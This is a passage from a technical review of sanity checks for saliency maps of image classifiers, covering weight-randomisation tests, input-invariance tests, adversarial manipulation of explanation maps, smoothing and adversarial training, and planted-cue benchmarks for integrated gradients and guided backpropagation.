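This control is more informative than the comparison with pure noise, because two integrated gradients maps of the same image share a factor computed from its pixels, and noise lacks that factor. The control is also useful for comparing two trained networks. If their unsigned maps have a rank correlation of 0.4 on images like these, the agreement may come entirely from the pixels.

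Software that shows absolute values gives the same colour to evidence for and against a class, which hides changes of sign. Sundararajan and Taly used separate colours, and as they randomised the network, parts of a handwritten 8 visibly changed from positive to negative. The trained network's map marked whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. Scaling every map to the same range of colours also hides changes in the sum of the attributions. By completeness, this sum equals the difference between the logits for the digit and for the black image, and it approached zero as the network became random. Adebayo and colleagues included signed correlations and signed pictures in their full paper, but argued that viewers would not usually notice a property such as the sum.

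Signed display helps only if people read it correctly, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that this needed more study. Another option is to leave out the multiplier and show only the average gradient. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compared this form of integrated gradients with the usual one in the cascading test on an Inception network. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of the usual form. The signed rank correlation was near zero for both forms from the first randomised layer on. On MNIST networks trained on shuffled labels, the digit was visible only in the maps that included the multiplier.

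According to these comparisons, the multiplier is the main reason the picture persists. But the SSIM did not drop to zero without it, and removing it also sacrifices completeness. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing maps with and without the multiplier to see how much of the visible structure comes from the image.

They also found that the effect depends on the type of data. For a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the maps changed quickly in both forms. Such a model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of their attributions. Positive and negative attributions cancel in that sum, so little of the input's structure remains.

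Some of the change in the image experiments may be numerical error. Randomising the weights made the Inception network's output much less smooth along the path, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues noted that this makes the approximation of the integral less accurate. The random network's map can therefore contain errors that the trained network's map does not, which makes the two look less alike. Using more steps to approximate the integral for the random network would separate this error from a real effect of the weights.

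### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

Guided backpropagation has no multiplier, so the defence of integrated gradients does not apply to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) defend guided backpropagation differently in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network marks the digit, and a reasonable map for a random network may mark it too. The maps then agree because of the images, whichever method produced them. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same of ImageNet, where one object usually sits in the middle of the picture.

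They describe this as confounding. The task determines both how the network is trained and which images the test uses, so the effect of training on the map is mixed up with the effect of the image. Their remedy is to average over several tasks t that the image x could belong to:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × P(t | x)

S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues used only the natural task for each dataset. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks for which they knew roughly where a correct map should be bright.

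In one of these experiments, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. For an intact digit, the trained network's guided map clearly differed from a random network's. In another experiment, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. Each network's guided map marked the object it had been trained to name, and so did its plain gradient.

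The third experiment used images that each combined a photograph from one group of five classes, such as espresso or banana, with a photograph from another group, such as baboon or payphone. The correct label was always the class from the first group. A ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet was trained further on these pairs, to an accuracy of about 77%. Before this extra training, its guided backpropagation maps marked both photographs, as did those of a ResNet18 with random weights. Afterwards, its maps marked only the photograph that determined the label.

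The evidence is example maps judged by eye, but the differences are large enough to refute the claim that guided maps are independent of the network. They do not show that the maps depend on the later layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with completely random ones, so the early filters differed too. In their tasks, a network can learn filters that hardly respond to rectangles or baboons, because these never matter for any class, and guided backpropagation can show this weak response. In an ordinary photograph of a cat and a dog, however, the network needs filters for both animals, and the later layers determine which animal counts towards which class.

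Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that the weight test may be too weak to choose between methods if guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass it on suitable tasks. They would prefer to compare methods on the kind of task someone intends to use them for.

### How much of the network survives randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two kinds of test that give contradictory results. They ran both on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks. Under weight randomisation, guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the other test, they blurred the 30 patches with the highest attributions, one after another, and measured how fast the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the other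 three methods on this test.

One reason they give is that the weight test favours noise. SSIM compares two maps A and B patch by patch, using the formula

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where the μ are the mean attributions in a patch, the σ² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the second fraction nearly vanishes. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance is not negative, no method can be expected to score better than one with zero covariance. They prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference. A method that used the weights only as the seed for a random number generator would therefore pass with an excellent score, since any change to the weights would produce a completely different map.

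In deep ReLU networks, plain gradients statistically resemble noise, and integrated gradients do so to a lesser degree. For both methods, the low similarity between maps made before and after randomisation may therefore be partly due to noise that was already in the trained network's maps.

The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the lower layers, it cannot affect the network's output, whatever the upper layers do. A correct map must therefore give that pixel zero both before and after randomisation. In a VGG-16 with only its first 12 layers still trained, maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation still marked faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and left out skin, grass and the surface of a lake.

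Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose that one group of neurons is at least K times as active as another, and that a neuron above them combines both groups with random weights. Binder and colleagues show that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most

½ − (1/π) arctan(K/√r)

where r is the number of weak neurons divided by the number of strong ones. For equal groups and K = 5, this is 6%. With ten times as many weak neurons it is still only 18%. Regions with strong activations in the last trained layer will therefore probably stay prominent in the map.

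Skip connections add to the effect, because they carry a layer's input past its weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's logits for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Because the network had changed only a little, a completely different map would have misrepresented it.

These arguments justify some of the similarity between guided backpropagation's maps in the cascading test, but not all of it. When every weight is random, as in the X-ray example, no trained layer is left to explain the similarity. Even when the lower layers keep their trained weights, new output weights should change which features count for the class and which count against it. Integrated gradients shows this as a change of sign, but guided backpropagation cannot show most of it because it discards negative signals.

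Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test has the usual limits of tests that alter pixels. A map that marks the main object tends to do well, because blurring that object usually lowers the class probability, and a guided map can mark the object without showing anything specific to the class. Binder and colleagues accept the original premise that a map should depend on the weights. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether randomisation changes a method's maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

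### Repaired versions of the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) introduced two modified tests that address these objections, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) examined them in more detail.

The smooth version of the weight-randomisation test reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It averages each map over 50 copies of the image with different random noise added, before comparing the maps from the trained and randomised networks. It also randomises from the bottom up, so that no learned features reach the upper layers intact. On ImageNet, averaging made the gradient methods' maps before and after randomisation much more similar, while the similarity for guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18.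 Noise therefore accounts for some of the gap, but most of it remained.

The efficient version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's attributions into bins, as in a histogram, and computes the entropy ξ, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative increase in entropy once the whole network is random:

score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

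The reasoning is that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered than a map of a trained one. This score reversed the original order, ranking guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

The reversal is weak evidence for guided backpropagation. The original question was whether the map changes, but the score measures the change in the entropy of the map's histogram, which ignores where the attributions are. The maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) mark different pixels but have the same entropy, so a method whose map changed from the first to the second would score zero. Entropy can also rise less in a gradient map that is already noisy.

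Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test's scores and rankings stayed the same under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. On this check, scored from 0 to 1, the original version got between 0.52 and 0.69 across their settings, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. The modified versions usually scored higher than the original, but often by less than the variation between runs. For integrated gradients and a related method on VGG-16, all three versions scored between 0.52 and 0.55.

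Randomising the network changed the maps from every attribution method tested, at least to some extent. Binder and colleagues recommend counting any change as a pass, and by that standard all the methods pass, including guided backpropagation. The methods' rankings changed considerably from one version of the test to another, and maps made of random numbers did not always rank last.

### Object detectors and recent networks

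An object detector draws a box around each object as well as naming it, so one can make a map for the class or for the position of one side of the box. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested both methods, with and without SmoothGrad averaging, on three detectors trained on everyday photographs. For 15 images, they compared the maps of the trained and fully randomised detectors by eye. They gave points for changes such as a new texture or range of values, and deducted points if the randomised map looked like an edge detector's output or contained artificial patterns:

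| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the detector matters more than the saliency method. However, guided backpropagation got its top score on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector contains no ReLUs, which makes its guided maps plain gradients. Only the results on the other two detectors test guided backpropagation. On Faster R-CNN, the guided maps of the randomised detector showed a checkerboard pattern, which kept SSIM high even when the pattern shifted across the image.

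Their criteria for passing were lenient, because a single change could be enough. They state that all the methods pass the weight test, but in their conclusion they describe the SSD maps as insensitive to randomised weights. They also trained an SSD detector for marine debris on random class labels and disturbed boxes. Both methods' maps differed from those of the properly trained detector, although for some objects they differed only in intensity and texture.

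Studies from 2026 still use the weight test, and their results depend on the network and the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied it to a vision transformer for medical images. Of the methods compared, integrated gradients changed most when all the weights were randomised, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 between the maps before and after. The transformer's built-in map kept a similarity of 0.963, even though its ranking of regions had partly reversed and its top tenth of regions overlapped with the original top tenth by 10.9%, where chance would give about 10%. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values, because it is high whenever all the attributions are of similar size. For example, the maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) have opposite rankings but a cosine similarity of 0.995.

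*Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised every convolutional and linear layer of ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and compared the maps by rank and by HOG. Integrated gradients and LayerCAM kept the most rank structure, slightly more than two forms of relevance propagation at about 0.25. It is unclear whether that figure reflects the network or the image without a control like the one Sundararajan and Taly used.

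*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers of VGG16. For SplitLRP, one of the methods it proposes, the maps from before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper acknowledges the objections of Binder and colleagues and presents the test as one diagnostic among several. Cedro and Chlebus combined weight randomisation on a ResNet-50 with a check that shuffles the image's pixels. The pixel check doesn't test whether a map depends on the network's weights, since an edge detector's output would also change when the pixels are shuffled.

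### Reading a pass and a failure

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition for any explanation method and presents guided backpropagation as failing it. The test can only rule methods out. Passing shows that the map depends in some way on the weights, which could also be true of noise.

When a map stays the same after randomisation, the failure is also ambiguous until other possible causes have been checked. It helps to confirm that the network's output changed, and to use images for which the trained and random networks would be expected to produce maps that highlight different places. For integrated gradients, the similarity between the maps should also be compared with the similarity obtained by multiplying the same image by random numbers.

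Guided backpropagation's maps do depend on the network, since Yona and Greenfeld's maps changed with training, but they depend very little on the later layers. The choice of images does not explain this weak dependence, because Khakzar and colleagues used photographs with several kinds of object, where maps for different classes should differ, and the guided maps hardly differed. Guided backpropagation can therefore reveal what a network ignores altogether, but it is poorly suited to showing why the network chose one class over another. Similar guided maps from two networks are weak evidence that the networks decide in the same way.

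Integrated gradients depends on the network's weights, since the signs of its attributions change as soon as the top layers are randomised. This is a modest result, because the plain gradient's signs change just as readily and random signs would give the same correlation of zero. The picture that remains after randomisation comes mostly from multiplying by the image. An unsigned heatmap in the shape of the object therefore provides little information about the network, and agreement between two such heatmaps needs to be checked against the signed attributions.

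## Tests that change the image slightly

The randomisation tests detect maps that stay the same when they should change. Other tests alter the image in ways that barely affect the network's output, and treat any large change in the map as evidence against the method.

### Adding a constant to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits in which black is 0 and white is 1. They then made a second network for images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black is −1 and white is 0. The weights w stayed the same, and only the constants b in the first layer changed. If m is the shift, replacing b with b − w · m cancels it:

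w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

The two networks therefore have the same outputs and input gradients for corresponding images. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also produce the same map for both networks, a requirement they call input invariance.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. They depend only on the weights and on which neurons are active, and the shift changes neither. Passing shows little about a method, because an edge detector would also pass. Adding the same number to every pixel doesn't change the differences between neighbouring pixels.

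For integrated gradients, the result depended on the baseline. The maps differed when the baseline was all zeros for both networks, because zero means black for the first network and white for the second. They were identical when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in each dataset. For example, suppose the first network has the logit 2x₁ + x₂ and receives the image (1, 0), while the second has the logit 2x₁ + x₂ + 3 and receives the same image as (0, −1). With a baseline of zeros, the attributions are (2, 0) for the first network and (0, −1) for the second. With the baseline (−1, −1), which is black in the second network's encoding, the second network's attributions are also (2, 0).

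The natural reply is to shift the baseline along with the images. The multiplier then stays the same, since (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, and so do the gradients, because every image on the path moves by m. This works for any m, including two harder cases from Kindermans and colleagues. In one, they added a checkerboard to every digit, and it appeared in the integrated gradients maps. In the other, they calculated a shift that made a drawing of a cat appear. They kept a uniform baseline in both cases, although the second network's equivalent of a black image was the checkerboard or the calculated shift. Using that equivalent as the baseline would have restored the original map.

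The test is still a useful warning about preprocessing. Image software often subtracts the average colour before classification, so a baseline of zeros represents the average colour instead of black. Two networks with different preprocessing need baselines that represent the same picture, or their maps will differ for a reason unrelated to what they learned.

### Attacks on the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for barely visible changes to an image that alter the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They changed each pixel by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. One version of the attack lowers the attributions of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third pushes attribution into a chosen region. Each version takes up to 300 small steps in the direction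 that most increases the difference between the maps.

They ran the attacks on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. For integrated gradients, they used 100 steps and an average image as the baseline. They measured the rank correlation between the unsigned maps from before and after each attack, and the overlap between the maps' 1,000 highest-ranked pixels.

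Even randomly adding or subtracting 8 from every pixel reduced the overlap between the top 1,000 pixels before and after the change to below 30% for integrated gradients, the plain gradient and DeepLIFT. But those 1,000 are at most about 2% of the pixels, and the overall shape of the maps changed little. The deliberate attacks changed the maps much more. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

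Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack by every measure, though the attacks worked on it too. Averaging gradients from many images along the path probably helps. The multiplier may also help, because it barely changes when each pixel changes by at most 8. Some of the stability may therefore come from the image and not from the network.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose what the new map should look like. They adjusted the image to minimise

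‖h(x + δ) − target‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

where h is the map, g is the network's output, δ is the change to the image and γ sets how strongly to hold the output fixed. For each of six methods, including both integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, they took 100 pairs of photographs and used the map of one as the target for the other. A photograph of a dog could thus get the map of a cat. The attack closely reproduced the target for all six methods on VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, and the class probabilities typically moved by about 0.001 in total.

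Dombrowski and colleagues could alter guided backpropagation maps with imperceptible changes to the image, even though these maps barely depend on the class or on the later layers. A guided map depends on which ReLUs the image activates, and an attacker can search for tiny changes that switch the right ones on or off. Nie and colleagues had found that the guided map of a panda hardly changed when they altered the photograph to fool the classifier, but they did not design that alteration to change the map.

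### Curvature, kinks and depth

An attack on a gradient map changes the image so that the output stays constant but the gradient points in a different direction. In a space with one dimension per pixel value, the image moves along a surface of constant output, like a person walking along a contour line on a hill. The gradient on a hill points straight uphill, at a right angle to the contour, so if the contour bends sharply, the uphill direction changes within a few steps while the height stays the same.

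Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a bound:

‖n(x) − n(x₀)‖ ≤ |λ| d(x, x₀)

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the distance between the two images along the surface, and λ is the surface's largest curvature nearby. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 1 turns the gradient by 0.1 radians, or about 6°. The same step along a circle of radius 0.1 turns it by about 57°.

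The bound guarantees a stable map where curvature is low, but it does not prove that high curvature makes a map unstable. It applies only to the plain gradient of smooth networks. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) derives a related bound for integrated gradients in a model with a single nonlinear unit. That bound grows with the curvature, the slope, and the distance between image and baseline. The evidence that guided backpropagation has a similar weakness comes from experiments.

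In a ReLU network, the surfaces of constant output consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners, where the curvature is infinite. Each ReLU switches on at a boundary in the input space. Its output is zero there, so the network's output stays continuous, but the gradient jumps because the weights on paths through that ReLU start contributing to it.

Stacking layers multiplies the number of boundaries. The function t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks, and ten copies in a row give 512. The output of the ten copies still lies between 0 and 1, but the gradient is either 1,024 or −1,024 and changes sign every time x increases by 1/1,024.

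Trained networks are less extreme, but *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that in plain ReLU networks, gradients look more like white noise as depth increases. One way to explain this is to treat the gradient as a sum over all paths from a pixel to the output that run through active neurons. If 90% of the active neurons in each layer stay active for a neighbouring image, about 59% of the paths stay active after five layers, but only 12% after 20, so the two images' gradients have little in common. The problem is much milder in residual networks, which have skip connections.

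The number of pixels also affects how easily an attacker can change the map. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron whose weight vector has length 1. Random changes of ±ε to every pixel mostly cancel, and shift the neuron's weighted sum by about ε. An attacker who matches the sign of every weight can shift it by up to √d × ε, where d is the number of inputs. The factor √d is 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and 55 for one of 32 by 32. In their experiments, small photographs were harder to attack. With a single neuron, the attack would also change the output. In deeper networks, the direction that changes the map most can differ from the one that changes the output most, so an attacker can change the map without changing the output.

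### Should the map stay the same?

Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the network is fragile, not that the saliency methods are broken, because a correct gradient map has to change when the network's local response changes.

This defends the gradient as a description of the network's local response, but most users want to know the effect of a larger change, such as how far the score for "dog" would fall if the dog's head were missing. Covering the head in both the original and the altered photograph again produces two nearly identical pictures. Unless the network reacts very differently to those two pictures, the score should fall by about the same amount for both photographs. A map that changes completely between the photographs is therefore a poor answer to the user's question, even if it is a perfectly accurate gradient.

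Some of the change may also concern the network's output on images that never occur. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that a function defined only on a surface, such as the set of realistic images, can be extended to the surrounding space with freely chosen derivatives at right angles to the surface. In the earlier dataset where two pixels are always equal, adding k(x₁ − x₂) to the logit changes no output on the data but adds (k, −k) to the gradient. A pathologist studying tissue has no use for k, but a developer who worries about tampering needs to know about it, because an attacker can make the two pixels unequal.

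If someone could have tampered with the image, an unstable map is a problem however one interprets the instability, because that person may be able to choose what the map shows.

### Smoothing the gradient

SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise εₙ:

SG(x) = (1/N) × Σₙ ∇F(x + εₙ)

The gradient of ReLU(x) is 0 at x = −0.01 and 1 at x = 0.01. If we average the gradient over many copies of each input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the averages approach 0.46 and 0.54, so the difference shrinks from 1 to about 0.08. *SmoothGrad* (2017) also applied this averaging to integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and found that the maps looked more coherent.

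Replacing each ReLU with softplus, a rounded version given by (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)), has a similar effect. A smaller β makes the bend gentler. With β = 10, the two gradients in the example become 0.475 and 0.525. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a single neuron, using softplus is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a suitable kind of noise. They also showed that their upper bound on curvature is proportional to β. They used softplus only to compute the map and kept the original network for classification.

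In their experiments, a β of about 1 recovered the original map from a manipulated image for all six methods. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps also worked less well than attacks on the ordinary ones. SmoothGrad gave comparable protection for the two methods they tested it on, the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation. But it needs one pass for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50, whereas softplus needs only one.

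A SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of the network's average output over noisy copies of the image, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average output. This can be closer to what the user wants to know. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measured infidelity, which is how badly a map predicts the effect of perturbations on the output, and found that the right amount of smoothing can reduce both infidelity and instability. However, *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range of brightness, and attributes as much as 12.6% noise in SmoothGrad maps to this.

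Smoothing can also hide differences between networks. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist small perturbations. The average SSIM between the two networks' plain gradient maps was 0.239. It rose to 0.377 when they used guided backpropagation for the ordinary network and kept the plain gradient for the other. Using SmoothGrad for the ordinary network multiplied the similarity by up to 1.4. Bansal and colleagues warn that such methods can make two very different classifiers appear to use the same evidence.

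Some of the similarity that SmoothGrad adds may be real, because averaging over noise makes the ordinary network's output less sensitive to noise, as the other network's already is. This explanation doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, because its map need not be the gradient of any function. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that with a small β, plain gradient maps start to look like guided ones. A clean, stable map made with heavy smoothing should therefore go through the randomisation tests again.

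### Training the network differently

Adversarial training makes the network itself less sensitive to small changes in the image. At each step, it looks for the small changes that most increase the error, then trains the network on the altered images.

Bansal and colleagues added random noise to 1,735 ImageNet photographs and compared the gradient maps before and after. The average rank correlation between the maps was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained networks as for ordinary ones. Much of that ratio is due to the ordinary networks' low correlation, which must have been below 0.03 because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The adversarially trained networks were also less accurate, at 51% and 56%, compared with 69% and 76% for the ordinary ones.

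Other studies report effects in the same direction. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) shows examples in which adversarial training made gradient maps much harder to attack. According to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), networks that resist perturbations have clearer maps in general, even without adversarial training.

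Bhusal and colleagues tested integrated gradients on three image datasets. Adversarial training made the maps more similar under random noise, but it worsened their relative output stability. This measure is the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits, and lower is better. It rose from 7.26 to 9.19 on Fashion MNIST and from 5.56 to 5.60 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training is meant to make the logits change less, so the ratio can rise even while the map becomes more stable. Adding a blurring filter inside the network brought the Fashion MNIST figure down to 8.56.

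Adversarial training made the maps more stable without appearing to make them less faithful. In a test that removes pixels, the score of integrated gradients rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on small colour photographs and barely changed on Fashion MNIST. However, the networks' accuracy on the ImageNet subset fell from 96% to 71%. In a separate study, 65 graduate students trusted classifications more when they saw gradient maps from the adversarially trained networks, but this measures the maps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

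Adversarial training cannot help to explain a network that is already in use. It produces a different network, which may rely on different evidence.

### Reweighting the path

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* leaves the network alone and changes how integrated gradients shares out the output. At each step along the path, ordinary integrated gradients divides the change in output among the pixels in proportion to each pixel's gradient times its change in value. The new method, ERIG, uses these weights instead:

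wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i at that step. A large value of the setting τ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small one puts almost all the weight on the pixels with the largest gradients. The weights sum to 1, so completeness still holds. The paper proves an upper bound, proportional to 1/τ, on the part of the map's instability that comes from changes in the weights. Most of its experiments use τ = 3.

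The researchers measured stability by applying 50 random perturbations to each image and recording the largest change in the map. On average over eleven networks, ERIG was about 47 times as stable as the next-best method. On scores that depend on the ranking of the pixels, such as insertion, ERIG was close to its strongest rival, 0.44% better on ImageNet and 0.40% worse on photographs of pets. The overlap between map and object improved by about 24%. Under deliberate attacks on six of the networks, ERIG was about 90 times as stable as the better of integrated gradients and one related method.

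The factor of 47 averages three measures, and two of them depend on the absolute size of the attributions. Dividing every attribution by 100 would improve those two a hundredfold without changing how the map looks. The third measure corrects for size. ERIG still beat the next-best method on this measure for all six ImageNet networks, but by smaller factors of 1.4 to 13, and it did worse than every other method on one network for pet photographs.

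A more basic concern is that nearly equal weights produce a stable map whatever the network does. Take the function 0.2x₁, which ignores the second pixel, at the image (1, 1) with a black baseline. Integrated gradients gives (0.2, 0). With τ = 3, ERIG gives about (0.101, 0.099), so a pixel with no effect receives almost half the attribution, which violates the dummy axiom. ERIG also violates linearity, because multiplying the function by ten to get 2x₁ changes the attributions to about (1.58, 0.42), which is not ten times the previous ones. Two networks that differ only in the scale of their logits can therefore get maps with different proportions.

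This problem does not affect the ranking-based scores, because 0.101 still ranks above 0.099. The paper acknowledges that these scores ignore the size of attributions, and that stability alone does not guarantee faithfulness. It also gives some evidence that the weights are not nearly equal everywhere. On 100 ImageNet photographs, they were closest to equal where the output was flat, and concentrated on fewer pixels where it changed quickly. The experiments did not include a weight randomisation test, which would help show how much of ERIG's stability comes from ignoring the network.

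## Tests with a known answer and tests that remove pixels

Randomisation tests can show that a map is insensitive to the network, but not that it marks the wrong pixels, because nobody knows which pixels an ordinary network relies on. An experimenter can detect a wrong map only by using a network for which those pixels are known in advance. The experimenter can plant a cue in the training images and check that the network learned it, or set the network's weights by hand.

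### Planting a cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs in images where every bird was pasted onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then correctly classified 97% of backgrounds that had no animal in them, so it had learned to use the background. For 190 images, they compared each method's map with a mask that put all the importance on the background. Integrated gradients had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70 with this mask, the highest of 15 methods. The plain gradient scored 0.62, guided backpropagation 0.58, and random noise close to zero.

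They also weighted the mask by the method's own map of the background without the animal. Against this second mask, integrated gradients scored 0.85 and guided backpropagation 0.82. But a method could score well here without depending on the network at all. An edge detector marks the visible bamboo the same way whether or not a dog stands in front of it, so its map of the full image would probably agree with a mask weighted by its map of the bamboo alone.

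The 97% shows only that the network could use the background; it may have used the animals too. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same images and found that it was highly accurate on animals alone, on backgrounds alone and on both together. A map that marks part of the dog may therefore be correct even though it disagrees with the mask. The paper raises a similar objection to an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), which had found that some methods were more likely than others to overrate unimportant features.

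Zhou and colleagues address this by making everything except the cue useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species and replaced every label at random by coin toss. Then they introduced the cue by altering only the images whose new label was positive, for instance with a watermark. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most 50% on new images, so a network that reaches 95% must be using it. More generally, if each of two labels is kept with probability r and flipped otherwise, the expected accuracy without the cue is at most the larger of r and 1 − r.

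The region counted as correct must include every place where an alteration could have appeared. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. The network might classify an image as negative because the top watermark is missing, and a map that marks the empty top edge would then be correct.

The score is the share of absolute attribution that falls inside this region F:

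share(F) = Σᵢ∈F |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, the share should have been close to 1, but no method achieved this consistently. The best, GradientSHAP, averaged 69%, in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. It marked watermarks more reliably when they were present than when their absence was the evidence.

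Zhou and colleagues tested neither integrated gradients nor guided backpropagation. GradientSHAP is closely related to integrated gradients because, like expected gradients, it averages gradients along lines from many baselines. Its result is a reason for caution about integrated gradients, but it doesn't show how that method would have performed. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a dry run by training a network that is certain to use a known feature and checking that their chosen method finds it.

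### Cues that the user does not expect

A planted cue is easy to recognise in a map if one knows where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether maps would also alert someone who did not know about the cue. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays in the pre-puberty group, one of five age groups, and planted the same kind of cue in knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a network as reliant on a cue if adding the cue moved more than 85% of other images into the cue's class. In networks they counted as normal, adding the cue moved less than 10% of these images into that class.

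They then compared maps by SSIM. The figures are for hands, knees and dogs, in that order:

| Comparison | Good result | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image: reliant network's map and a mask of the tag | High | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 |
| Tagged image: normal network's map and a mask of the tag | Low | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |
| Tagged image: maps of the two networks | Low | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 |
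| Untagged image: maps of the two networks | Low | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |

Guided backpropagation matched the tag best whether or not the network relied on it, as one would expect of a method that tends to mark any sharp edge in the picture. A highlighted tag in a guided backpropagation map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

Integrated gradients has the same problem. On the dog photographs, its match with the tag was 0.79 for the reliant network and 0.77 for the normal one, so a user could learn almost nothing from the marked tag. The difference between the two networks' scores is more informative than either score. For hands, knees and dogs, the difference was 0.21, 0.06 and 0.02 for integrated gradients, and 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07 for guided backpropagation. By this measure, guided backpropagation did at least as well overall, despite its higher rate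 of false alarms.

The last row represents a user who has only images without the tag. Guided backpropagation maps of the two networks looked much alike, so this user would have had little warning. The integrated gradients maps differed more, but maps also differ between normal networks trained separately, so a difference alone does not indicate a hidden cue. Even a perfect map could not mark a tag that isn't in the image. When the planted cue was a slight blur of the background, it was hard to detect with any of the methods, even for someone who knew about it.

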